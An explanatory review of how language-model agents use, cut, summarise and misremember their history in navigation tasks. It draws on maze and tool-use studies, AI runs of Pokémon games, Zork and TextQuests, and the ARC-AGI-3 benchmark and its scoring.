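| WebShop | 23.3 | 40.0 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 54.9 |
| TextCraft | 67.5 | 71.3 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 83.0 |
| FrozenLake (a grid with holes) | 63.5 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.5 | 68.4 |
| Hangman | 75.1 | 85.3 | 88.9 | 85.1 | 87.5 |
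| 2048 (a number puzzle) | 65.6 | 66.9 | 70.6 | 70.9 | 73.0 |
| Rush Hour (a sliding-block puzzle) | 40.3 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Average | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 72.5 |

The full history gave the worst score in every environment. Summaries did about as well as plain clipping, so Wan and colleagues infer that summaries help mainly by removing old turns. With the full history, training raised the average score only from 54.4 to 59.0, and the trained model still did much better with a shorter history.

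In the maze, the model scored higher when the harness kept fewer turns at each cut. It scored 83.0 with one turn, 73.0 with three and 53.0 with six. Clipping may suit the maze especially well because every observation gives the agent's position, the goal's position and the adjacent walls, so an agent that has forgotten everything can still continue. But it has no list of visited cells, so it escapes a dead end by varying its moves rather than by searching systematically.

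Retrieving old turns can undo some of the benefit of clipping the history. When the harness clipped the history but also fetched the two past turns most similar to the current one, the maze score was 55.5, compared with 73.0 for clipping alone at the same average prompt length. Wan and colleagues attribute the lower score to the quality of the retrieval. Another possibility is that the most similar past turn often comes from the same cell, so it shows the agent the move it should avoid repeating.

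Other models benefited less consistently. Clipping raised Llama-3.1-8B's average by less than one point over the six-turn window. GPT-4o-mini gained about five points on average, but it did best with the full history in ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld it scored 62.0 with the full history and 54.5 with clipping. Both tasks require the agent to remember what it has already checked, and there the facts in the log seem to have helped this model more than inertia hurt it.

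*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tradeoff in tasks that models see as images. Across its 17 environments, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 46.6% of the easy versions and 26.0% of the hard ones. In four of the environments, the researchers gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models only the current turn, the last two turns, the last four turns or the full history. Performance generally improved up to about four turns and fell with the full history.

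One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made good use of longer histories in a maze seen from above but got worse with them in a sliding-block puzzle. A full history in these tasks contains many outdated images, so the decline may have come less from imitation than from the difficulty of finding the current state among them.

### When cutting causes repetition

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with the same Qwen3-8B model. They used CodeGym, where an agent solves problems by calling software tools, and counted a loop whenever the agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. Loops occurred in 29.0% of runs with the full history. When the harness summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, the figure rose to 57.3%. Dropping the older history instead raised it to 65.3%.

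They then tested the effect of a single entry by making two versions of each of 300 histories, one with the latest call and its result and one without. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the entry was included and in 48.8% when it was left out. Recording a call therefore makes an immediate repeat much less likely, though a long series of similar turns may have a different effect later.

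What the agent loses may explain the difference between the two studies. In Wan and colleagues' maze, the next observation repeats most of what the agent needs. In CodeGym, the result of an earlier call may exist only in the history, so an agent that has lost it has a reason to make the call again.

Gemini models also looped more when the harness compressed their history. Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping rate was 2.9 times as high with compression as without it. This comparison exaggerates the effect of compression if longer tasks are harder, because only long runs triggered compression.

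### Ignoring a wall that is still in the prompt

A model may not use the record even when it is kept. Wang and colleagues show an episode in which Claude Sonnet 4 has 20 steps to cross a 9×9 maze from the lower right to the upper left. Its prompt includes every earlier image, action and response.

The agent goes up four cells and left two. At its eighth and ninth actions it tries left and then up, and both times gets the response that it cannot move into a wall. It goes down two cells, finds more walls and returns. It recognises the cell, writing "I'm back to this position", but doesn't mention what happened there. At actions 17 and 18 it tries left and up again and hits the same walls. It then states that down is the only open direction, although it first entered the cell from the right. It goes back down the branch it has just left, and the episode ends.

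An automated labeller listed six of the agent's moves as retries of blocked directions. Tracking the agent's position shows that only actions 17 and 18 were retries. Of the other four, two were attempts to go left from new cells and two were successful moves up. The same labelling method found repetitive actions in more than 60% of runs across VisGym, so that figure may be too high.

Chen and colleagues found the same kind of neglect using a stricter definition. In about a quarter of the runs with compressed histories, Qwen3-8B repeated, word for word, a call that was still in its prompt. Summaries that listed past actions hardly helped, and 52.0% to 62.7% of those runs contained loops. When the harness blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result, the model still generated one in 71.3% of tasks.

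In one run, the agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It had one tool to find an unvisited server and another to record it as visited. It never used the second tool, so all three of its searches returned the same server.

Chen and colleagues trained the model on such episodes to prefer the action that later ended a loop over the one that had continued it. Loops fell from 57.3% of runs to 6.1%, and the average number of steps fell from 15.0 to 4.7. But the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, so for this small model the loops mostly wasted steps rather than causing its failures. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

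### A summary that recorded the loop

A summary can also describe a loop explicitly. In an example from Wan and colleagues, GPT-5-mini wrote that an agent stuck in a maze had oscillated between (1,9) and (1,8), occasionally reaching (1,7), without getting closer to the goal. It added that the agent should explore to the right from (1,8) or (1,9) to escape. Wan and colleagues do not report the agent's later moves, so it is unknown whether the agent used this advice.

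The advice was also less useful than it looks, because the agent had correctly identified the loop but only roughly located the way out. According to the summary, going right from (1,8) leads to (1,9) and then to (1,10), where the agent had already been. The untried exits were probably to the right of (1,10) and below (1,9), where the only wall the agent had seen was above it. The summary also describes these cells as a vertical corridor, although the agent moved between them by going left and right.

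Wan and colleagues found similar faults in summaries for a web research task. They examined 15 failed runs, and in seven the summary left out a line of inquiry that had already failed. Ten summaries stated uncertain claims as facts. Because all the runs were failures, these counts don't show how common the faults are in general.

Summaries also seemed to make the research agent overconfident. With summaries and no recent turns, it answered before its step limit in 64% of runs, and 37% of those answers were correct. With clipping alone, it answered early in 29% of runs, and 56% of those answers were correct. Keeping six recent turns alongside the summaries largely removed the problem.

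### Free notes and grid maps

Toh and colleagues' hidden-digit test allows a closer comparison of notes and maps. With the *image history*, the agent sees all its earlier glimpses and a list of its moves. With *notes*, it sees only the current glimpse and the thoughts it wrote at earlier steps. The *grid map* adds coordinates to the notes. The agent calls its starting point [0,0], works out its new coordinates after each move and writes down what it sees there. No program checks the arithmetic or draws the map, so the record is a list of places labelled with coordinates.

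The table gives the revisit rates, first with one hidden digit and then with two.

| Model | Image history, % | Notes, % | Grid map, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.7 / 10.0 | 5.3 / 13.6 | 3.6 / 20.2 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 5.6 / 10.6 | 16.3 / 45.0 | 6.1 / 13.3 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 4.2 / 6.3 | 15.8 / 45.1 | 8.1 / 13.6 |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 46.7 / 54.7 | 34.9 / 64.2 | 20.2 / 46.6 |
| Claude-5-Opus | 9.6 / 20.2 | 18.8 / 25.4 | 8.6 / 13.6 |
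| Claude-5-Fable | 7.3 / 12.6 | 17.0 / 19.7 | 6.5 / 9.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35.8 / 49.3 | 44.4 / 71.6 | 26.2 / 46.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 12.5 / 26.3 | 20.3 / 33.0 | 8.1 / 22.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, highest effort | 9.9 / 20.7 | 13.9 / 25.8 | 8.6 / 24.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 22.1 / 39.7 | 34.2 / 53.6 | 16.4 / 29.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 20.1 / 17.2 | 61.8 / 62.3 | 39.0 / 55.2 |

Every model revisited less with the map than with notes alone, except Gemini-3.1-Pro when there were two digits. With two digits, Gemini-3.7-Flash uncovered about 61% of the strokes with either record, but it needed 34 moves with notes and 19 with the map, so the moves the map eliminated were mostly wasted.

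Structured records can also help after exploration ends. In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) had agents explore small city maps and then answer questions about them. Ordered lists of places and graphs of their connections substantially improved route planning. How the agents explored made little difference to their answers.

### Where a map doesn't help

The results support giving agents a structured record, as did the lists that Park and colleagues' harness compiled on task grids. But the results don't show that such a record is always better. With two digits, five of the eleven configurations in the table revisited less with the image history than with the map. Some of this difference arose because agents with the image history stopped sooner. GLM-4.6V, for example, made almost five times as many moves with the map as with the image history.

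Fewer revisits didn't always lead to better answers either. With two digits, the map raised Gemini-3.7-Flash's accuracy from 6% to 28%, but Gemini-3.6-Flash's fell from 15% to 10% even though its revisit rate fell by more than two thirds. Toh and colleagues also report that the map made digits with closed loops, such as 0 and 8, harder to recognise. Gemini-3.7-Flash's accuracy on these digits fell from 57.5% to 45.0%, but Claude-5-Fable's rose from 32.5% to 50.0%. Each of these figures comes from only 40 runs, so they are weak evidence for an effect in either direction.

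Assembling the glimpses into one picture, which helped Claude-5-Opus, also removes the arithmetic errors, but accuracy depends on when the agent sees the picture. Gemini-3.7-Flash named both digits correctly in 38% of runs when the picture was visible throughout, and in 51% when it explored with notes and saw the picture only at the end. Toh and colleagues suspect that a half-finished picture leads models to commit too early. GPT-5.6-Terra took 7 steps to name a single digit with the picture always visible, and 24 with notes. Its search with notes was inefficient but gathered more evidence, and the model was more accurate once it saw the assembled picture, at 56% compared with 31%.

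Gemini-3.7-Flash did best when it could write files and run code. It wrote programs, without being told to, that pasted its glimpses together, and it named both digits correctly in 63% of runs. GPT-5.6-Terra worked out a similar procedure and saved it in memory that persisted between runs, but followed it in only about 2% of runs.

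## Pokémon and text adventures: getting lost over thousands of steps

The hidden-digit runs in the previous section were short enough for the harness to keep every glimpse in the prompt. A language model playing Pokémon may need tens of thousands of turns, so the harness has to cut or summarise the history, and the agent then depends on what it has written down.

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s. The player walks through towns, caves and buildings seen from above, trains creatures to fight, and wins eight badges, then crosses a cave called Victory Road to face the final opponents. The maps have dead ends, ledges that the player can jump down but not climb, and floor tiles that send the player spinning across a room. The player can pass some obstacles only with an item from a much earlier location, so an agent that walks in circles may be lost,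 or it may be in the right place without the item it needs.

Below, a *step* means one turn of the model, not one pace of the character. One step can include several button presses, and the harness determines how many.

### Claude in Mt. Moon

In February 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at Pokémon Red. The harness supplied screenshots, a navigation tool and a knowledge base of notes that the model could edit. A second instance of Claude helped maintain the notes.

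*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an account from the first weeks of the stream, describes the second attempt, in which Claude spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, an early cave with a few levels. Claude kept choosing a route that looked closer to the exit but was a trap, and avoided the longer one that led out. This is the same failure as in the corridor example from the first section, on a larger scale. Claude also edged along solid walls looking for exits and tried to talk to opponents it had already beaten.

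According to the account, a person needs 26 hours on average to finish the game. A commenter doubted that figure, and the author conceded that it leans toward regular players. The commenter remembered playing at age eight or nine and not being able to find the way out of the first room.

That attempt ended at 35,000 steps for a different reason. Claude never worked out that the player has to talk to a character called Bill before the story can continue. It walked in circles, re-entered the same buildings and suggested that the game might be broken. A better map would not have helped, because no unexplored exit led onward.

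One-way moves also undid progress. According to GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red*, Claude spent dozens of hours trying to leave Cerulean City. When it got out, it jumped down a ledge to talk to someone outside the gym, which put it back in the city.

### Gemini with a map

Joel Zhang, a developer with no ties to Google, started a similar stream on 28 March 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes his harness, which handled much more of the task for the model.

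A program read the game's memory and passed the relevant facts to the model as text. The prompt contained instructions to explore and a map that labelled each explored tile with its type and number of visits. The agent could call two other instances of Gemini, one to plan routes and one to solve boulder puzzles. Another instance criticised the agent's play every 25 turns. The harness summarised the history every 100 turns and condensed the summaries every 1,000 turns.

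At one point Zhang removed the screenshots, and the model played about as well without them. In navigation, this agent was therefore more like the text-maze agents than like Claude, which had to find the walls in an image.

Gemini finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours. A second run, during which the harness stayed fixed, took 406.5 hours. The Safari Zone, where the player may take only 500 paces per visit, needed 17 attempts in the first run and 5 in the second. The second run used an improved harness, a newer version of the model and a different prompt, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to halving the time. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang says that his interventions in the first run were general improvements, except for one hint about talking to an opponent twice to get a key.

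Even with the map, the agent was still drawn to nearby goals. *Gemini 2.5* describes "topological traps", where the objective looks close but can only be reached by a detour. On one floor of the Rocket Hideout, a building full of spinning tiles, the agent had to go the long way round to reach the correct staircase to the south. The route-planning instance solved the whole puzzle in one go when the harness gave it the task, so the same model could evidently compute the route. It may have failed as the main agent because it was choosing only a few moves at a time, or because its prompt was full of other information. The planner's fresh prompt removed both problems.

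Two more incidents show that agents can get stuck for very different reasons. When the team's health was low, the main agent wrote repeatedly about healing or escaping, and for long stretches stopped calling the route planner. The report calls this "panic" and links it to worse reasoning, based only on observation. On a sloping road, the agent spent four hours stuck on a tile because moving off it normally required pressing buttons faster than the harness allowed. It escaped with a move that flies the player to a town. A person playing the original game could not have been trapped there, so the harness was at fault.

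### Three later Claudes

Later Claude models got much further with a harness that still had no map of explored tiles. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a viewer's account edited by Julian Bradshaw, follows them up to May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game. Mt. Moon had become easy by then. Opus 4.5 got through it in about 1,000 steps, or roughly four hours of play at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pace. The table shows where the later models lost most of their time.

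| Model | Place | Time stuck | What it missed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Silph Co., an office tower | Just over 50,000 steps | A key card lying on the floor | It picked up the card on one of many return trips |
| Opus 4.5 | Pokémon Mansion | 112,000 steps | How the switches affected the barriers | It eventually came across the key it needed |
| Opus 4.5 | Victory Road | About two weeks | The switches that the boulders belong on | Hershey restarted the game with Opus 4.6 |
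| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road | Months | The same switches | Opus 4.7 replaced it |
| Opus 4.7 | One puzzle in Victory Road | Nearly a day | That the boulder had to go farther left | It kept pushing |

According to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*, Opus 4.5 was in Victory Road at 230,000 steps. It spent about 70% of those steps in Silph Co. and the mansion. The rest of the game went fairly smoothly, so an average speed for the run would be misleading.

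In Silph Co., the agent rechecked floors for weeks, much like the agents that reopened empty drawers. Unlike those agents, it had passed the object it needed, a key card. It treated items on the ground as worthless and often mistook the card for an unimportant character, so even with a perfect list of visited rooms, it would only have concluded that it had finished searching.

The mansion was hard because its switches change which barriers are open. A note such as "the east passage is closed" is therefore true only for one setting of the switches. Opus 4.5 couldn't connect the switches with the barriers and kept writing down wrong conclusions.

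Viewers disagree about why Opus 4.6 struggled in Victory Road. According to the account edited by Bradshaw, the cause was poor vision, and Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every possible tile. A commenter on the same post replies that Opus 4.6 could see the switch but usually dismissed it as decoration. It had once noted what a switch looked like, but deleted the note while tidying its files. If so, the failure came first from reasoning and then from memory.

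Opus 4.7 recognised the switches easily, without the tool Hershey had added for zooming in on the screen. Hershey had also added a tool for saving screenshots, but the account doesn't describe it as decisive.

### False notes

In Pokémon Red and Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes the guard wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original games. Gemini 2.5 Pro set out to find the tea several times, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over. More searching could not correct this mistake, because each building without tea made the remaining ones look more promising.

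*Gemini 2.5* calls the general problem "context poisoning". A wrong statement enters the agent's goals and summaries, and the harness shows it to the model at every turn, while the observations that might have contradicted it drop out of the prompt. The critic is a weak safeguard because it reads the same context, and the report names the critic as one source of these fixations. Zhang adds that the critic's suggested next steps came from its training data and were often wrong.

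For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. Several of the earlier errors didn't recur. The report suggests that the instruction may also have kept the agent from using some helpful knowledge.

Claude's worst note-taking error came during its third attempt. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports that Claude deliberately let its whole team faint to get out of Mt. Moon. The game returned it to a Pokémon Center on the side it had come from, but Claude concluded that it had crossed the mountain and deleted all its notes on the cave. Hershey had given it a better memory system before this attempt, with separate files for short-term and long-term notes, but the system had no way to distinguish finished tasks from unfinished ones.

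*On getting unstuck* goes further and identifies false beliefs that Claude had written down as the common factor in its long delays. That explanation comes from Claude Opus 4.7, which the essay's author had asked for its favourite moments of being stuck, so it deserves little weight on its own. The individual cases are better evidence, but nobody restarted an agent from the same position with the false note corrected to see how much of the delay the note caused.

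Accurate notes helped. Opus 4.5 searched the Safari Zone in about 8,000 steps but left behind the Gold Teeth, which the player trades for the ability to push boulders. Much later it realised that it needed them, and it used its notes to get back quickly.

Keeping the full history instead of notes also causes problems. When Gemini's context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history rather than form new plans. The report calls this observation anecdotal, but it is consistent with the experiments on conversational inertia. Zhang's summaries kept the context shorter, but a wrong conclusion could persist in them.

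### What one public run can show

TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 took 6,470 steps and OpenAI's earlier model o3 took 18,184. Opus 4.5 used more steps in Silph Co. alone than those two totals combined. These counts can't be used to rank the models, because the developers gave them different tools and information and counted different things as a step.

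The Claude runs aren't fully comparable with one another either. Before Opus 4.5 played, Hershey marked the spinning tiles as impassable for the navigation tool and made the harness wait until the character stopped spinning, according to a list of changes that Joshua Levine quotes. Opus 4.7 could send more button presses in one step than its predecessors, which lowers its step count, but it played without the critic and without some of the advice in earlier prompts.

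Luck also matters. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches a Pokémon to dig its way out of caves. Earlier models had used digging when confused, and doing this in Victory Road resets the boulders. One commenter thinks keeping the item would have slowed Opus 4.7 but not stopped it from finishing the game.

All the models were also trained on text about Pokémon. In the first Gemini run, the model recalled that the way out of Cerulean City was behind a tree on the east side. Earlier Claude models had been stuck at this point for a long time. Success there shows recall more than exploration. The models seem to recall much less about individual puzzles, so the caves and towers test navigation better than the overall route does.

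A few comparisons keep more of the setup the same. Zhang ran Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same harness as 2.5 Pro, and the smaller model often failed to find even fairly simple paths, which is reasonable evidence that the model matters. *Research Notes*, which tried Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Hershey's basic code, stresses that performance depends heavily on the tools.

The harness can do enough of the work for even a system that isn't a language model to finish the game. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a program that finished in under a week by picking from a list of choices, with Claude Opus 5 helping it out of dead ends.

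A single run can prove that a particular model and harness can finish the game, or that an agent can stay in one building for 50,000 steps, but it can't show how often either happens. When the developer stops a run, it is also hard to tell whether the agent would have got through later. Opus 4.5, for example, escaped from two places where viewers had given up on it.

### Zork's maze

Text adventures don't require the player to interpret images. The game describes each location in words, and the player types commands such as "go north". The best-known trap in the genre is the maze in *Zork*, a game from the early 1980s. The maze's rooms have the same description, and going north and then south doesn't necessarily lead back to the starting room.

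If an agent lists the rooms it has visited by description, the list will have only one entry however far it walks, because every room has the same description. The agent can't map the maze on a grid either, because the exits don't fit on one. People solve the maze by dropping objects to tell the rooms apart.

Suppose a maze has three rooms, A, B and C. North from A leads to B, south from B leads to C, and south from C leads to A.

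| Move | Actual room | Object found there | Object dropped | Place on a grid map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | none | coin | (0,0) |
| North | B | none | bottle | (0,1) |
| South | C | none | rope | (0,0) |
| South | A | coin | none | (0,−1) |

The grid map puts A and C in the same cell and also puts A in a second cell. The agent can tell from the objects that there are at least three rooms and where three of the exits lead. Without the objects, the log would contain four identical descriptions, which would also fit an agent that had never left one room.

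Depth-first search also needs a change, because it assumes that the agent can go back the way it came. Here the route from B back to A runs through C, so the agent has to learn that route before it can backtrack.

In *Stuck in the Maze*, a hobbyist's report from 2026, two small models, Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 4 26B, mostly scored 0 or 10 out of 350 points in *Zork*. In the maze, the agent tried one direction after another for more than ten moves without dropping items as markers or making a map. Part of the problem was a software setting that discourages repeated words, which made the model less likely to give "go north" twice in a row, even when that was the right path.

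### Reading a map out of a story

A reader can piece together a map of a text adventure from a walkthrough. *MANGO* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can do this, using 53 mazes from such games. The model read the start of a walkthrough and then answered questions without playing. For some questions, it was given a starting place and a list of moves and had to say where they led. For others, it had to find a route between two places.

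The hard questions involved moves that weren't in the walkthrough, usually the reverse of ones that were. In *Zork*, for example, the walkthrough goes down from the Dome Room to the Torch Room, then south twice to the Altar. To get from the Altar to the Dome Room, the model has to reverse both the order and the directions, which gives north, north, up. Ding and colleagues checked the reversed moves in the actual games and discarded those that didn't work, so the questions left out exits like those in the maze, where going back in the opposite direction may not work.

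GPT-4, the best model at the time, found a working route for 55% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones. GPT-3.5 found one for 15% and 3%. People correctly answered every question in a random sample. On the questions about where a list of moves led, GPT-4 scored 83% on the easy ones and 58% on the hard ones, but these scores are slightly inflated because a wrong place name earned partial credit for letters it shared with the right one.

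The models had all the facts in the prompt and didn't have to choose where to explore. Their errors therefore came from building or using the map, as they did with the room networks that Momennejad and colleagues described in words. These results are for models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

### TextQuests: playing with the whole history

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) had models play 25 games by Infocom, the company behind *Zork*. Unlike the Pokémon harnesses, its harness never shortened the history, which could exceed 100,000 tokens. The models had no map, notepad or other tools. Each model played every game for up to 500 steps, once without help and once with the official hint booklets in the prompt. The score is the share of a game's essential checkpoints that the model reached.

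| Model | Progress without hints, % | Progress with hints, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.0 | 18.1 |

The booklets give graded, often cryptic hints rather than a list of moves. For the first three models, they closed about half of the gap to a complete game, which suggests that much of these models' shortfall came from not knowing how to solve the puzzles rather than from getting lost. For the last two models, the booklets closed a tenth of the gap or less. These models may have been unable to apply the hints, or the booklets may have made an already long prompt harder to use.

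Phan and colleagues also describe failures of memory and navigation. In *Zork I*, models recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. Others went in loops or proceeded as if they held an item they had never picked up. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own history. MANGO's hard questions tested the same skill using a supplied walkthrough instead of the agent's own moves.

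As the history grew, the agents repeated old actions more often, as Gemini had in Pokémon. No summary had removed or distorted anything, so false memories can arise even when an agent has the full history. It is unknown how much of the lost progress these failures explain, because Phan and colleagues don't count them.

The harness also saved the game after every step and let the agent return to any earlier point. The agent could therefore undo a mistake that would normally be permanent, such as pushing a boulder into a corner, and lose only the steps taken since the save. Phan and colleagues report that this noticeably improved play.

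### Where the newest models stand

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a harness that supplied only screen images, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The aids Gemini used in its first run, such as tile data from the game's memory, are no longer necessary for finishing a game of this kind. By then, Gemini models had also completed Pokémon Blue without the map and the specialised helpers, though they could write their own pathfinding programs.

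Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also beat FireRed from screenshots alone. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a run in a separately built harness, with the model playing a Chinese fan translation. The model won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and had reached the next stretch of road when the run stopped at its 2,000-turn limit.

A model cannot have memorised a walkthrough of a newly written game. *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* reports that in August 2026 Claude Opus 5 solved a ten-room text adventure that a blogger had written from scratch to test models. The player has to collect three keys, and the main obstacle is a room that rotates when the player turns a crank next door, which changes the connections between rooms. The game has far fewer rooms than a Pokémon game.

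Agents are still weaker at learning from one long game to the next. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, repeatedly and found little evidence that experience improved their play.

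## ARC-AGI-3: the same model with and without its earlier reasoning

Agents that play Pokémon can recall much of the game from their training. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, was designed to prevent this. The games are new and come without instructions, so the agent must work out what its buttons do and what counts as winning. The games are also an unusually clear test of the harness. In September 2026, the same model at the same effort setting scored 62.7% when the harness discarded its reasoning after each move and 98.6% when the reasoning was kept.

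### Games without rules or goals

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, describes turn-based games in which the agent receives a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action each turn. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last action. Nothing changes between turns, so the agent can think for any length of time before acting. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys and flowers.

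Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. Random moves beat many models in the text mazes, but they achieve very little here after the tutorial, because the designers aimed to reject any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that someone has finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48%.

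The games come in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 *semi-private* games for its official scores, which requires sending them to the companies whose models it tests, and keeps another 55 fully private for a competition. The technical paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. Both descriptions imply that the sets differ in difficulty, so scores on different sets are not interchangeable.

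### Counting actions

The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time. For each level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the number of actions the agent took. The level score is

*S* = min { 1.15, (*h*/*a*)² }

and it is zero if the agent doesn't finish the level. The game score is an average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent finished. The total is the average over all games.

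ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the baseline at the upper median of the people who finished the level, which is the third-best person when four or five finished. The baseline was originally the second-best person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this let luck distort the scores, because one unlucky early choice could put a player far behind such a strict baseline.

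Suppose a game has five levels and an agent finishes four of them.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.90 out of 15, so the agent gets 32.7% for the game. If it had matched the baseline on the first four levels, it would have scored 66.7%.

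ARC-AGI-3's score was inspired by SPL, the path-length measure for navigation, according to the technical paper. The new score is fairer to an agent without a map, because the people who set the baseline also had to explore. It is also harsher, because an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% instead of the 50% it would earn under SPL.

Only actions in the game count towards the score, so an agent can reason at length, run code or simulate many plans without lowering it. ARC Prize stops the agent once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as a human typically does.

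### From 0.5% to 100%

ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The *Standard* harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model select notes to carry forward. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the company's own features for managing context, which preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

The table shows official scores. Those for December come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

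| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard, % | Provider Adapter, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November.

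### What the July harness threw away

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had already finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers looked at the logs and found that the model thought for a long time before each action and made little progress. They traced much of this to two features of the official harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. On the next turn, the model could see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans or conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

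Second, once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes at least one character, at most 42 frames fit. The technical paper mentions a level of the game vc33 that takes a person about 50 actions. Even an agent that needed no more actions than that would lose the beginning of the level before reaching the end.

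OpenAI then ran the model with two settings it uses in its own products. With *retained reasoning*, the model's private reasoning stays in the conversation, as it does in Codex. With *compaction*, the software summarises a conversation that has grown too long, whereas the official harness cut off the beginning. The researchers noticed that with its reasoning retained, the model spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Compaction helped it keep what it had learned over longer runs.

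On the public games, the two settings together raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text the model generated to a sixth. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI reports tokens rather than action counts, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from finishing more levels and how much from finishing them in fewer moves. The result also doesn't show how much each setting contributed.

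An ARC-AGI-3 frame shows only coloured cells, so the agent's only record of what the cells and buttons mean is what it has already tried and concluded. In Wan and colleagues' maze, each observation repeated most of what the agent needed, which may explain why agents there did better with most of their history removed.

### What agents did wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two earlier models failed with the official harness. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote a solution for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 replays, and checked the findings by hand.

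The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that one key turned the container, and saw by step 6 that another applied the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated one new game as Breakout, and in other games the models tried to play Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. They wasted actions testing the rules of those older games.

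Models sometimes won a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. That level was forgiving enough that the error didn't matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things, but the model built on its false theory and never recovered.

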